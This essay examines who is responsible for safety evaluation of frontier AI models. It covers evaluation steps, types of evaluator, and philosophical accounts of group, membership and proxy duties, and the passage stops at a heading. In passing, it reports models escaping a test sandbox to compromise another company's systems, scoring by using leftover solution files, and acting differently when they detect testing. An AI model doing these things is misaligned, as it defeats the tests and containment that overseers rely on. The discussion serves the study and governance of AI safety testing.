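# Who Is Responsible for Safety Evaluation of Frontier AI: Employees, Contractors, Auditors and Volunteers

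## The parties to a safety evaluation and the kinds of duty

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or tends to do, something seriously harmful, and whether its safeguards work. The evaluations that matter most concern frontier models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines these as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art, and calls the companies that produce them developers. Familiar developers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In a typical evaluation, researchers give a model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Some evaluations measure a model's capabilities, in hacking or biology for instance. Others look for bad behaviour, such as lying or doing things nobody assigned. Deliberately trying to make a model or its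 safeguards fail is called red-teaming.

Developers have committed themselves to safety testing in published policies, and lawmakers have begun to require parts of it. Under both, the developer is the duty-bearer, the person or organisation that owes a duty regardless of who does the work. Employees do most of the testing, and outside firms, nonprofits, government institutes and people whom no one has commissioned do the rest. It is not obvious which of them would have failed in a duty if a dangerous model were released after poor testing.

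### One evaluation from plan to publication

Anthropic released its model Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 with a system card, the report in which a developer describes a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) is more than 200 pages long, and its chapter on chemical and biological weapons gives a good view of one evaluation from start to finish. The best guide to the general order of the steps is NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which a network of government institutes from nine countries and the European Union wrote for outside evaluators. It covers only automated tests, not red-teaming or the interpretation of results.

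An evaluator first settles why the test is wanted and what exactly it should measure. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a summary from Britain's AI Security Institute, includes a suggestion from France's institute to ask which decision the work will inform and what result would change that decision. Anthropic asked whether the model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a known weapon, and whether it could replace the few world-leading specialists whom a team would otherwise need to develop a new one. Anthropic itself wrote these two thresholds, which it calls CB-1 and CB-2, but outside organizations helped with the tests. SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science helped develop long virology tasks, and Dyno Therapeutics worked with Anthropic on an RNA-design problem that 57 human participants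 had already attempted.

Somebody then has to build the test environment, which means writing the code, choosing which version of the model to test, and setting up a sandbox, an isolated space from which the model cannot affect other systems. Testers learn little about what a model knows if it refuses dangerous questions, so Anthropic's red-teamers generally worked with an earlier "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards. The builder also searches for prompts and settings that bring out the model's real ability, a process called elicitation. NAAIMES recommends tuning on roughly 70 to 80 per cent of the test items and reporting a score only from the remainder. An evaluator who tunes on the scored items will overestimate the model. Mistakes with the sandbox are worse, because the test itself can then cause harm. In 2026, OpenAI models got out of an internal test and compromised the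 systems of another company, Hugging Face. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) uses the incident to argue for closer outside scrutiny.

Running the test is partly mechanical, with small trial runs to catch bugs and then a full run with complete logs. But much of the evidence on Mythos 5.1 came from people. Internal and external panels tried to plan catastrophic attacks with the model's help and scored that help from 0 (no more than a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (insight comparable to a world-leading expert's). The biologists' median score was 2. Two chemists rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. In a separate exercise that Anthropic ran with Frontier Design Group, PhD biologists worked with specialists in language models on a defence against an engineered crop disease. The best team of generalists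 outscored one of the teams with plant-disease specialists on every measure.

Interpreting the results requires judgement. On the two long virology tasks the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic regards as notable. On a test of designing DNA that evades commercial screening, it met all the criteria for one of ten pathogens, but Anthropic doubts that this test is very informative about real viruses and plans to drop it. From this evidence the company concluded that the model may have crossed CB-1 and had not crossed CB-2. For CB-2 it relied on weaknesses that no single score measures, such as poor strategic judgement and a shortage of new ideas. The people interpreting results also need to read transcripts, because a model can score well by finding a solution file left in the environment, or can behave differently when it notices signs that it is being tested.

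The remaining steps are the decision on release and publication. Anthropic released the model in two forms, a public one that blocks dangerous biology and hacking and one with looser safeguards for vetted users, and published the system card alongside. Anybody could then dispute its reading of the evidence, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz did when Mythos 5.2 followed in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepted the company's call on CB-2 but rejected its call on another threshold, for AI that dramatically speeds up research. Mowshowitz cited an outside estimate that AI was accelerating research inside Anthropic about 1.9-fold, and perhaps as much as threefold. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had based the same call partly on seeing no sustained doubling. Mowshowitz could publish the objection but had no say in the release.

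### Who can do which step

Anthropic ran the majority of its Mythos 5.1 evaluations in-house. It also engaged external evaluators, whose input "contributes" to its risk determinations and its launch decision. Seven kinds of party can take part in such evaluations, and their ties to the developer vary considerably.

| Party | Tie to the developer | Steps open to it |
|---|---|---|
| Employee in an assigned role | Works for the developer and acts in its name | All of them, including the decision on release |
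| Contracted evaluator | Outside firm or person whom the developer pays to build or run evaluations | Planning, building, running, interpreting |
| Independent assessor | Outside body that takes no fee from the developer for its judgement | The same steps by its own methods, and publishing its own findings |
| Auditor | Outside body that checks claims and practices against a stated standard | Reviewing how others carried out each step, and signing a report |
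| Government institute | Public body, often testing by agreement with the developer | Much the same as an independent assessor, plus guidance for other evaluators |
| Volunteer tester | No job or commission, sometimes a prize | Mostly running attacks on models open to the public, and reporting the results |
| Former insider | Past employment or advisory role, with knowledge but no present role | Advising on plans and interpretation, and speaking publicly |

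The boundaries between these categories are not firm. Anthropic hires crowd workers through data-work platforms for safety evaluation and adversarial testing, and this scheme counts them as contracted evaluators, although few people think of them when they hear the phrase. It also runs a bug bounty, which offers payment for reports of flaws and attracts people whom nobody commissioned. The same person can also move from one category to another. TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* recounts that Beth Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 after three years as a researcher, partly believing that a neutral third party should develop evaluations and partly expecting to be more effective as an outside critic. The nonprofit that Barnes founded, now called METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), became one of the main independent assessors. METR, Britain's institute and Frontier Design all tested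 Mythos 5.2 before release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

### Evaluation, verification and audit

People in the field use "evaluation", "verification" and "audit" loosely, which matters once duties attach to these words. Brundage and colleagues define evaluation as any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of AI models, AI systems or the organisations that operate them. (A safety evaluation, which tests a model and its safeguards, is narrower.) Verification means confirming whether a specific claim is true. An audit is a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets the applicable standards. Brundage and colleagues also propose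 graded levels of assurance for audits.

Producing the virology score of 0.81 was evaluation, and an outsider who reran the task to check the score would be verifying it. An auditor would also want to know whether Anthropic ran the tests its own policy calls for, whether its records support what it published, and whether the people who decided on release had seen the bad results along with the good ones. An evaluator doesn't need to ask these questions to do excellent work, and an auditor can answer them without testing a model.

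Older texts may use "auditor" for someone Brundage and colleagues would call an evaluator. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023), for example, counted tests of AI systems as one of five categories of audit.

*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the industry group Frontier Model Forum on practice among its member developers, divides outsiders' work into confirming the developer's results, testing its safety claims by different methods, and supplementing its staff where they lack expertise or time. Someone who supplements the staff does part of the developer's own job, while someone who confirms its results checks that job, so their duties, or the people they owe them to, probably differ.

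### Owing the work, doing it and answering for it

Calling a developer "responsible" for safety evaluation can mean that it must ensure the evaluation is done, that its own people must do the work, or that it answers for the result if something goes wrong. These duties are separate, and a developer may have one without having all three.

Suppose a homeowner hires a builder to put up an extension, and the builder hires an electrician to wire it. The builder promised safe wiring and so has a duty to provide it, but did not promise to do the work personally. Hiring the electrician was delegation, which means giving someone else the work that a duty requires. If the electrician does the work well, the builder's duty is discharged, which means that what it required has been done and the builder owes nothing more. Delegation does not by itself transfer the duty. If the electrician never turns up,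 the homeowner still has a complaint against the builder. The duty would move only if the homeowner agreed to release the builder and look to the electrician instead. The electrician does take on some new duties, to the builder under their agreement and, most people would add, to whoever is going to live in the house.

Some duties cannot be delegated. A singer who has promised to sing at a wedding does not keep the promise by sending another singer, however good. Whether a duty can be delegated depends on whether the person undertook to do something personally or only to see that it gets done.

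Accountability is having to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Liability is legal exposure to damages or penalties. If the wiring starts a fire, the apprentice who made the bad joint may have to explain the mistake to the boss but owe no damages. The builder may have to pay under the contract even after choosing the electrician with care.

Rules on frontier AI already make developers responsible for work that outsiders carry out. Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", as quoted by Charnock and colleagues. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance.

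### Two claims that would keep the duty inside the company

The first claim is that only employees acting in their assigned roles can discharge a developer's duty to evaluate. The claim has some merit, because a company can act only through people, and a person's role is what makes their act the company's. An engineer who tests a model at home one evening has not performed the company's evaluation, and this is even clearer for a stranger who does the same. Practice seems to fit the claim. The Frontier Model Forum describes risk assessment as the work of internal teams, who know the systems and how the company built them, and holds that outside assessments can complement internal processes but do not replace them. The Forum speaks for developers, who have an interest in that view. But even Charnock and colleagues, who want outsiders to have far more access, agree that most outside evaluators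 have reached models only through an external interface, which lets them see little of the developer's internal safeguards.

Where a rule requires an external evaluator, employees cannot satisfy it by testing the model themselves, so they cannot be the only people who run the tests. A more defensible claim is that only employees can do the things that make testing count as the company's own: commissioning it, judging the results and deciding on release. Even this claim needs defending, because employees may not judge the results impartially. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early to meet a launch date, and Apollo Research worried that internal auditors would be lenient with colleagues they did not want to slow down.

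The second claim is that outsiders inherit no duty to evaluate, whether they do the work or are merely able to do it. On this view, a contracted evaluator owes the developer what the contract says and owes nobody else anything. This claim also has some merit, because duties usually come from something a person did or agreed to, and the outsider did not train the model or promise the public that it was safe. Outsiders also have little control over the conditions of testing, and it seems unfair to hold people to a duty when somebody else decides whether they can perform it. Dave Kasten of the nonprofit Palisade Research told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its public release, and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo said that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

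Much depends here on the word "inherit". Suppose a retired electrician lives next door to the extension and sees a bare cable through the window. Plenty of people would say that the neighbour ought to knock on the door, but hardly anyone would say that the neighbour has taken over the builder's job.

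## How a company's duty becomes duties of its members

The claim that only employees can discharge a developer's duty to evaluate assumes that a company itself, as distinct from the people in it, can have duties, and that those duties somehow pass to individual employees. Philosophers dispute both assumptions, and much of the recent argument concerns the work of Stephanie Collins. In *Duties of Group Agents and Group Members* (2017), Collins argues that a group's duties are not simply the sum of its members' duties, and that a group cannot fail in a duty unless at least one member has also failed in one.

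A hypothetical developer has a duty to find out, before it releases a model, whether the model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. Its evaluation team runs the tests, its deployment team puts the model online, and its sales department finds customers.

### Why the company itself can owe the duty

People often say things like "Britain has a duty to take in more refugees". Collins, in *The Tripartite Model* (2019), the opening chapter of *Group Duties*, points out that no single resident of Britain can do this, not even the Prime Minister acting alone. If the sentence is true, the duty must belong to Britain. The same is true of the developer. One biologist can run a virology test, but nobody can ensure alone that the company tests the model, understands the results and holds the model back if they are bad. The chief executive can order all of this, but the order will work only because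 other people have roles that involve carrying it out.

Collins needs the company to be an agent, something that makes decisions, because a river can also do things that no individual can, yet it owes nobody anything. On this account, an agent has states that work like beliefs and desires, makes decisions based on them, and keeps the whole set roughly coherent over time. A group can do this if it has its own decision-making procedure, such as votes, meetings or a chain of sign-offs. The procedure must also be able to take account of moral reasons. Collins thinks most procedures can, because the people who design and run them recognise such reasons.

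A group's voting procedure can produce a decision that none of its members would make. For example, a developer might have a release board of three reviewers who vote on three questions. The board releases the model if a majority answers yes to each question.

| | Did the tests cover the known threats? | Did the model stay below the danger threshold? | Do the safeguards hold? | Own view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
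| Reviewer A | Yes | Yes | No | Hold back |
| Reviewer B | Yes | No | Yes | Hold back |
| Reviewer C | No | Yes | Yes | Hold back |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Release |

Philosophers call this a discursive dilemma. It is one of the main reasons many of them treat a company's decisions as more than its staff's opinions.

Collins and Lawford-Smith (2015), in *Collectives' and Individuals' Obligations*, argue that groups can have the same kinds of duty as individuals, including duties to keep promises and to avoid causing harm. They are responding to the worry that organisations, even if they are agents, might owe only a few kinds of duty because they exist for particular purposes. An art gallery, to use Peter Singer's example, would breach its founding terms if it gave its money to the global poor. A developer's duty to test probably draws on both the duty to keep promises and the duty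 to avoid harm, since the developer has published promises to test and its models could hurt people.

Collins argues that coordination is what a company owes and its individual staff do not. The example is a difficult beach rescue, in which one lifeguard has to fetch the boat, another has to steer it, and everyone has to act at the right moment. If the lifeguards had never worked out who does what, they would almost certainly fail, because each would have to guess which part to play. A team that has worked this out can carry out the rescue and cover for lapses, so if one lifeguard does not drag the boat to the water, another will. The team controls whether someone drags the boat, though it may not control who does. Collins calls this structural control and holds that it is enough control for the team to have a duty.

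The developer's own duty is therefore to make sure that people reliably perform the necessary roles together. If its only virologist falls ill in the week of the test, it should have a second one or postpone the test. Collins gives two reasons why the company's duty is more than shorthand for the duties of its staff. First, it explains their duties, since the virologist has to run the test because the company has a duty to get it done. Second, individual duties change as people join, leave and swap tasks, while the company's duty stays the same.

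### What each member owes

Collins thinks an employee's duties can go beyond the job description. If a university ought to sell its investments in fossil fuels, then a lecturer there plausibly has some duty to push for the sale, although no lecturer's contract mentions it. Job descriptions are also vaguest for people in powerful roles, such as Prime Minister. In general, the people with the most power over whether a group does its duty have the most freedom to decide what their role involves. Gab, in *Institutions, Roles, and Agency*, makes the related complaint that theories on which an institution acts when its members perform their roles explain too little about how a person relates to the role.

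David Copp's proposal that members should do their part "as appropriate" goes too far the other way. Collins imagines a lecturer whose university will sell only if a rival does. The lecturer could persuade the rival's vice-chancellor to sell by promising to ruin the lecturer's own university from within, through terrible student ratings. Making and keeping that promise might even be right, but it can hardly be a duty the lecturer has as a member, because it means betraying the role.

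Collins settles on a membership duty to use one's role, as appropriate, with a view to the group doing what it ought to do. If the group has not yet assigned roles that would get this done in most likely futures, each member should use whatever role they have to get such roles assigned, for instance by putting the matter on an agenda. Once people have such roles, each should use their own with a view to the group succeeding. If Médecins Sans Frontières had a duty to work in Syria but no procedures for working there, its members would first have to press for the procedures. These duties are pro tanto, which means they have real weight but other duties can outweigh them.

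At the hypothetical developer, the lead of the evaluation team has to choose tests that could reveal the danger, assign every part of the work to somebody who can do it, arrange back-ups, and make sure that bad results reach the people who decide on release. If the schedule leaves too little time, the lead has to say so and ask for more. The lead has these duties because of what the position makes possible, whether or not the job description lists them.

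A colleague in sales usually owes almost nothing. The words "as appropriate" allow for members whose only duty is to check that there is nothing for them to do. But suppose the salesperson learns that a customer expects access on Monday and that the pathogen tests will run until Thursday. The salesperson should then tell the customer that the date may slip and tell the evaluation lead about the Monday expectation. The salesperson would have no duty to run the tests, or to force a delay by losing the customer on purpose, which would resemble the lecturer's plan.

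### Sharing the work fairly

Under Collins's definition, members are to work for some set of roles that would get the test done, but the definition does not specify which set. Schulz (2023), in *So What's My Part?*, argues that thinking harder about the group's duty cannot fill this gap. If ten guests at a birthday party together have a claim to the whole cake, it does not follow that Fernando gets a tenth, unless one adds that the guests should share it equally. Likewise, a student climate society that ought to hold a protest needs people to get permits, run the publicity and paint a banner, but its duty does not settle whether Aisha, Betty or Carlos should do the painting. Deriving the members' duties from the group's requires a further premise about what a fair division would be.

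How an evaluation team divides its work can make a large difference to its members' lives. Someone may have to stay up at night to monitor long test runs, or spend weeks writing test requests for help with mass murder. The lead could give the unpleasant work to the newest employee, rotate it, or leave it to whoever minds least. All three arrangements could produce the same test results, so choosing between them requires a view about fairness.

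Companies rarely hold this debate before every test. According to Schulz, someone in an organised group has already answered the question by drawing up roles and putting people in them. A lifeboat crew therefore doesn't need to discuss who will steer, while bystanders who borrow the boat do. People have to settle the question again wherever roles are vague or overlap.

Members still have a duty to do their share when that share is unfairly large. Schulz quotes the philosopher Anne Schwenkenbecher, who thinks it may be fine to give less towards a colleague's farewell present when others are giving too little, but much less so when somebody's life depends on the contribution. An overworked tester has a good complaint against the lead, but should probably finish the pathogen test before complaining, because lives may depend on it.

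### When the company fails and nobody seems to be at fault

People can fail in a membership duty through negligence or malice, as when a tester invents a result. They can also fail by building a bad organisation. Collins holds that the people who assign the roles, including the founders, fail if they provide no checks, no back-ups or too few staff.

Collins's most contentious kind of failure involves a reasonable mistake. Suppose Starbucks ought to ensure that its coffee growers earn a decent wage. Sam, an executive there, does nothing because she has good reason to think that her colleagues will not do their part, or that Ellie, who is very competent, will manage the whole thing alone. If Sam is wrong, Collins thinks she has failed in her duty, although nobody should blame her. Holly Lawford-Smith disagrees, arguing that a member who reasonably believes that acting is pointless has done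 all that the duty requires. Collins compares Sam to someone who lets a toddler drown in the reasonable but false belief that a rescue attempt would be fatal. This person has an excuse, but hardly anyone would say that they had fully done their duty. Collins seems to be right, at least for safety testing, because safeguards go unchecked if two testers each reasonably assume that the other has checked them.

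Collins needs these varied failures to support the argument's boldest claim, that whenever a group fails in a duty, some member has at some point failed in one too. Philip Pettit disagrees. Pettit argues that members may be blamelessly ignorant of the harm they do together, reasonably believe that they cannot make a difference, or act under pressure. Their responsibility can then fall short of the group's, leaving "a deficit in the accounting books", which philosophers also call a responsibility gap. The release board looks like an example. All three reviewers wanted to hold the model back, but the board released it, and the safeguards turned out to be useless.

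Building on work by Frank Hindriks, Collins replies that we should look for where things went wrong. Collins's own example is a group that votes, premise by premise, for the view that it may eat people. On the release board, reviewers B and C voted that the safeguards hold. If they did not believe it, they failed in a duty to vote honestly. If they believed it because they had barely looked at the evidence, they failed in a duty to deliberate properly. If they had done everything reasonable and still could not have found the truth, the board could not have found it either. Nobody has a duty to do the impossible, so the board had no duty to get this right. If the company caused the problem, for example by giving the reviewers one evening to read the results, the same questions apply to whoever made that decision.

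Someone chose a badly designed voting rule for this board. It allows the release to go ahead even when three reviewers all want to stop it.

The case is harder when members don't trust each other. Frank Jackson describes commuters who all drive at 80 when 60 would be safer, though anyone who slowed down alone would only cause dangerous overtaking. Thomas Smith gives them an intercom but supposes that none would believe the others' promises to slow down, so each driver seems to have an excuse. Collins replies that if the drivers worked for a delivery company, its founders or managers should have made it a place where people trust each other. Evaluators could end up in the same position before a launch if each expects the others to sign off on time and sees no use in objecting alone.

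If the managers could not have created that trust, Collins says, the company had no duty that depended on it. This implies that the better the staff's excuses, the less the company owed, which would be a strange thing to tell somebody harmed by an untested model. It also fits poorly with the story of Sam, in which Starbucks fails in its duty because of Sam's reasonable mistake. In the reply to Pettit, a reasonable mistake prevents the group's duty from arising at all, and it is hard to see how both can be right.

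Collins concedes that the argument is not a proof and rests on showing that the known counterexamples fail. Schulz tries to give a stronger argument. A duty has to guide action, and only individuals can act on it directly, so a group's duty must come with individual duties that would fulfil it if everyone did them. If the group's duty goes unfulfilled, Schulz concludes, someone has failed to do an individual duty. This does follow, but mostly because Schulz defines the individual duties as those that would together fulfil the group's duty. Someone who doubts that such duties always exist will have little reason to accept the argument.

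Collins and Pettit disagree less than they seem to. The deficit Pettit describes is a shortage of people to blame, while Collins says that someone failed but allows that the failure may be blameless. Both could agree that a company did wrong and that something went wrong among its staff, even though no member of staff deserves blame.

Copp's view is also partly compatible with Collins's. Copp defends a thesis that Ludwig discusses in *The argument from normative autonomy for collective agents* as the Collective Moral Autonomy Thesis. In Copp's cases, a group is to blame for an act but each member is blameless, because the member was following a proper procedure, had an excuse, or had a more pressing personal duty. A tester who leaves in the middle of the pathogen test to look after a sick child would have such a personal duty. Collins accepts that the child may come first, and says only that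 the duty to finish the test existed and was not fulfilled. Ludwig, however, denies that Copp's cases establish the thesis, and Szigeti, in *Are Individualist Accounts of Collective Responsibility Morally Deficient?*, argues that holding only individuals responsible leaves no deficit to fill. Botting (2011), in *The weak collective agential autonomy thesis*, defends a weak version of Copp's position that leaves ordinary ideas about individual responsibility unchanged.

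Real organisations often have too many candidates for blame. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is responsible for the outcome. Thompson's answer was to judge each official by what they contributed. Collins's argument doesn't help much with that, because it gives a reason to think that somebody failed, perhaps years ago when the company was designing its procedures, but no method for finding out who. Schulz usefully points out that blame does not divide as work does. If two blackmailers each do half of a job, sharing the work doesn't relieve either of half the blame.

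### A test that everyone thought someone else had run

Suppose the invented developer tests its model in March and finds nothing alarming. In April its engineers retrain the model, and the deployment team releases the new version untested, even though everyone has done their job. The evaluation team tests whatever other teams send it, and no one sent the new version. The deployment team's checklist requires the model to have an evaluation on file, and it had the one from March.

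A member can do their job and still fail in their duty as a member, so the first question is whether anyone could have used their role to prevent this. If the evaluation lead knew that engineers often retrain models after testing, the lead should have asked about it. Whoever wrote the checklist may also be at fault, because it doesn't distinguish one version of a model from another. Developers retrain models all the time, so bad design is by far the most likely explanation. The members of the two teams may have a good excuse, like Sam's, if each team reasonably relied on the other.

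If nobody could have foreseen the problem, Pettit might say that the company alone is to blame. Collins thinks it would be too demanding to expect founders to prepare an organisation for every new circumstance, and so would have to say that the company did not owe this particular test after all. Either way, people inside the company should do much the same things. Collins holds that even when no one was at fault, a group's failure can create new duties for its members, such as finding out whose belief was wrong and changing the procedure. Collins also holds that stopping something terrible is reason enough to act, even without an earlier failure. The staff should therefore take the model offline, test it and rewrite the checklist. An employee who does nothing at this point is to blame for that, even if the original mistake was innocent.

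### Who counts as a member

All of this applies to members, whom *The Tripartite Model* identifies by three conditions. First, members commit, at least tacitly, to following the decisions of the group's procedure, although they may occasionally break a rule. Second, the group's beliefs and preferences come from its members' actions, such as voting, speaking in meetings or deferring to others. Third, the group acts through its members, so what they do for it is also its own action. In this sense, a teacher who rejects evolution but teaches it because the state curriculum requires it is acting for the state. Collins and Lawford-Smith describe the third condition as acting within and because of one's role, which the engineer testing a model at home does not do.

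A group's members can also be groups. In Collins's scheme, the House of Commons is a member of the United Kingdom. Similarly, an evaluation team can be a member of a developer. The developer's duty then becomes a duty of the team, which in turn becomes duties of the people in it.

None of the three conditions requires an employment contract. A contractor who has worked in the developer's office for a year, speaks in its planning meetings and follows its sign-off rules seems to meet all of them. A crowd worker who receives prompts through a data-work platform has much less say. But Gendreau (2020), in *Group Duties*, a review of Collins's book, notes that in a group with a single leader, Collins accepts that members can provide input "at least in the minimal sense that they could leave". It is not obvious how that standard would exclude the crowd worker.

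Gendreau's main worry is about how much members have to know. A leader might sincerely decide for the good of the group, but do it by rolling dice. Someone who joined without knowing about the dice, and would leave on finding out, has not clearly taken on any duties by joining. Similarly, an engineer might join a developer believing that it bases releases on test results, when it actually bases them on the launch calendar. Collins's account also makes it rather easy to escape membership duties, because a member who stops being committed to the group's decisions stops being a member. Collins accepts this, but answers that such a person can still have ordinary moral duties, including a duty to press the group from outside.

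Schwenkenbecher (2020), in *The Epistemology of Group Duties*, doubts that a group's duties should depend so much on its type. Collins recognises three types: collectives, which have a decision-making procedure; coalitions, whose members share a goal and respond to one another without such a procedure; and combinations, which are all other groups. On Collins's view, only collectives can have duties of their own. If rival AI developers are a combination, then "the AI industry has a duty to test its models" can only mean that each developer, or each person in it, has some duty. Schwenkenbecher describes riding with two friends when one of them, Jane, had a bad fall. Schwenkenbecher went to Jane while the other friend, Alice, took the horses. On Schwenkenbecher's reading of Collins, two riders who divide the work with a glance are a coalition and have no joint duty, while two who say "you take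 the horses" are a collective and have one. It would be odd if a few words made that much difference. Schwenkenbecher would look instead at what each person knows and can reasonably expect of the others.

Collins has replied that we need to know who the agents are before asking what they know, and that talking alone does not form a collective, because all three conditions must hold. The riders had been choosing routes and speeds together all day, so they were probably already a collective, and their duty to help began when Jane fell. The type of group also affects what people should do. Members of a collective should work through its procedure, whereas members of a coalition should each work out the best joint plan and do their part in it.

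For a company, Collins's argument is stronger, since nobody doubts that a company has a procedure. But Schwenkenbecher's point about knowledge still matters inside the company. She thinks organised groups work well because their structure lets people rely on what colleagues will do, and the retrained model went untested because two teams wrongly relied on each other.

The cyclist is harder to classify. Schwenkenbecher asks whether he became part of the collective by joining in, and thinks Collins's scheme gives no straightforward answer. Collins is more definite about another outsider, the neighbour of the lecturer whose university should sell its fossil-fuel investments. The neighbour may have a duty to help persuade the rival university, but nothing she does will count as the university doing its duty, because she has no role there.

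## How people outside a company can acquire a duty to evaluate

Unlike Collins's neighbour, some people outside an organisation can act for it. When a law firm files a company's bankruptcy papers, for example, the company has filed for bankruptcy. Philosophers call this proxy agency. If it extends to safety testing, outsiders can do some of the tests a developer has a duty to do, but it would not follow that the outsiders have that duty themselves.

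### Testing on a developer's behalf

Ludwig (2017), in *Proxy Agency*, starts with the example of a spokesperson. A group chooses someone to deliver a message, and the audience knows about the arrangement, so when the spokesperson delivers the message, the group makes the announcement. This works only because the group authorised both the person and the message. Many proxies have more freedom. An investor who gives a manager power of attorney counts as buying whatever shares the manager buys, even if the investor never intended to buy those particular shares. But a guardian whom a court appoints to manage a child's money is not the child's proxy, because the child did not authorise the guardian.

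Garcia-Godinez (2026) stresses in *Proxy Responsibility* that a proxy need not be a member of the group. The principal authorises an action and the proxy carries it out. Principals can pass on only powers they have, so nobody can authorise an estate agent to sell someone else's house. Garcia-Godinez thinks an employment contract alone does not make someone a proxy, because the employee's conduct remains their own even though the employer takes on the consequences. Ludwig does count hiring by a human resources department as hiring by the organisation, but only because the organisation has given the department that authority. On either view, an outside firm with a clear commission to test a model can act for the developer.

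Whether the firm's work fulfills the developer's duty depends on what the duty requires. If the developer only has to ensure that someone competent runs the pathogen test, it doesn't need a proxy, just as the builder didn't need one for the wiring. Proxy agency matters when the developer itself must act, such as by declaring that a model falls below a danger threshold. In principle, it could delegate even that declaration, since companies already outsource some voting decisions to advisory firms.

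It seems that a developer cannot delegate understanding a test result, just as one cannot delegate the wedding singer's promise or, in Ludwig's example, buttering one's own bread. If nobody at the company reads an outside report, the developer does not learn from it whether its model is dangerous. Law or morality may also require the principal to do a task itself. Garcia-Godinez suggests that it may be wrong for a company to leave its employees' health and safety to a third party. Testing for danger could be another such task, although the European code of practice requires external evaluators, which suggests otherwise.

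Garcia-Godinez distinguishes permission, which lifts a prohibition, from authorisation, which gives someone the power to act for another. A bug bounty gives participants permission to attack the model but doesn't make them the developer's proxies. Their tests are their own, though the developer can learn from them like anyone else.

A firm that accepts a commission to evaluate a model takes on a duty to do so, since a proxy who accepts the role is obliged to do what the principal authorised. Principal and proxy can both be to blame for harm, as when an owner sells a defective house through an agent and both knew or should have known about the defect. Who owes compensation depends on the proxy's authority. The principal pays for harm the proxy does within that authority, and the proxy pays for harm it does by exceeding it, though the principal may still be liable for poor supervision. The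 developer keeps its own duty throughout, just as a builder does after hiring an electrician.

An outsider's duty can be connected with the company's without being the same duty. A rough way to tell them apart is to imagine that the developer had never owed anyone a test, but the danger was the same. An employee's membership duty would vanish, because it came from the company's, while the retired electrician next door to the extension would still have reason to knock, because the danger would remain.

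A duty to test is also different from a duty to warn. Testing takes skill, access to the model and often weeks of work, whereas a person can warn others with reasonable grounds for suspicion and somebody to write to. Several arguments that outsiders have a duty to test support only a duty to warn.

### Promises and reliance

The least controversial source of an outsider's duty is a promise. An evaluator who signs a contract to run twelve tests owes the developer twelve tests. But this duty is narrow. The developer can change the terms or release the evaluator, and the people whom the model might endanger have no say. An evaluator who runs all twelve tests well has kept the promise, even if a thirteenth would have been the useful one. Still, a promise to evaluate plausibly includes telling the client about an obvious gap in the tests, even if filling it would need a new contract, just as someone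 who pays for a wiring inspection would expect the electrician to mention a smell of gas.

People can also bind themselves without a contract. In *Filling Collective Duty Gaps* (2017), Collins uses "commitment" to cover promises, assurances and invitations to rely on someone. A commitment gives the other person standing to complain if it isn't kept, and it can arise from a glance or build up gradually. Suppose a volunteer tells other testers, "I'll check the model's answers about toxins," and they work on something else. If the volunteer then loses interest and doesn't tell them, nobody checks those answers, and everyone is worse off than if the volunteer had never offered. The volunteer owes it to the other testers either to do the check or to tell them promptly that it won't be done.

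The obvious worry is that generosity could turn into an unpaid job. A hobbyist who has tested every new model for two years may have readers who count on the next test, although the hobbyist never offered it. Collins suggests asking whether a reasonable person who knows the culture would conclude that people had exchanged commitments, and whether those people would admit it on honest, cold reflection. The hobbyist probably wouldn't. Even a volunteer who did invite reliance can usually end the duty by giving notice in time for others to step in. (Tort law has its own rules about when an undertaking creates liability.)

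### Being able to help

Some duties seem to need no promise. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, Singer (1972) argued that people in rich countries had a duty to help nine million refugees from East Bengal. The argument rests on a principle with a strong and a weak version. The strong version holds that people ought to prevent something bad if they can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. The weak version holds that they ought to prevent something very bad if they can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. Someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning should therefore wade in, even though it will muddy their clothes.

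Neither version of Singer's principle depends on how far away the victim is or how many other people could help. If a virologist can prevent a disaster with an email, it makes no difference that the developer is in another country or that a thousand other virologists could have sent it. Singer argues that even if £5 from everybody would be enough, that doesn't justify giving only £5, because not everybody is giving. But what others have already done does matter. A virologist who learns that a colleague has reported the problem and that the developer is fixing it need not report it again.

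Singer accepts that, as the world is now, his principle requires people to work full time to relieve great suffering, and he thinks reluctance to accept this is no argument against it. But a principle that requires people to prevent bad things doesn't necessarily support a duty to evaluate, because three hundred hours of unpaid testing could instead go to famine relief, where the benefits might be more certain. The passer-by can see the child and knows that wading in will work, while an evaluator often doesn't know whether there is a danger or whether anyone will act on the result. Singer's principle therefore supports a duty to give a warning that takes little effort much more strongly than a duty to run a long test.

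On the view Collins defends in *Abilities and Obligations*, "the virology community" can't have this duty because, like "the AI industry", it has no way of making decisions. Large, unorganised groups can still have abilities, since a mob can storm the Capitol although no member could do it alone. But if anyone has a duty to catch a flaw in a virology test, it must be particular virologists or an organisation they belong to. Individuals may also have a duty to get organised. In *Beyond individualism* (2019), Collins argues that people should signal that they are willing to coordinate when they could do more good together. A virologist might owe former colleagues a message offering to help check the test.

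### Professional codes and past work

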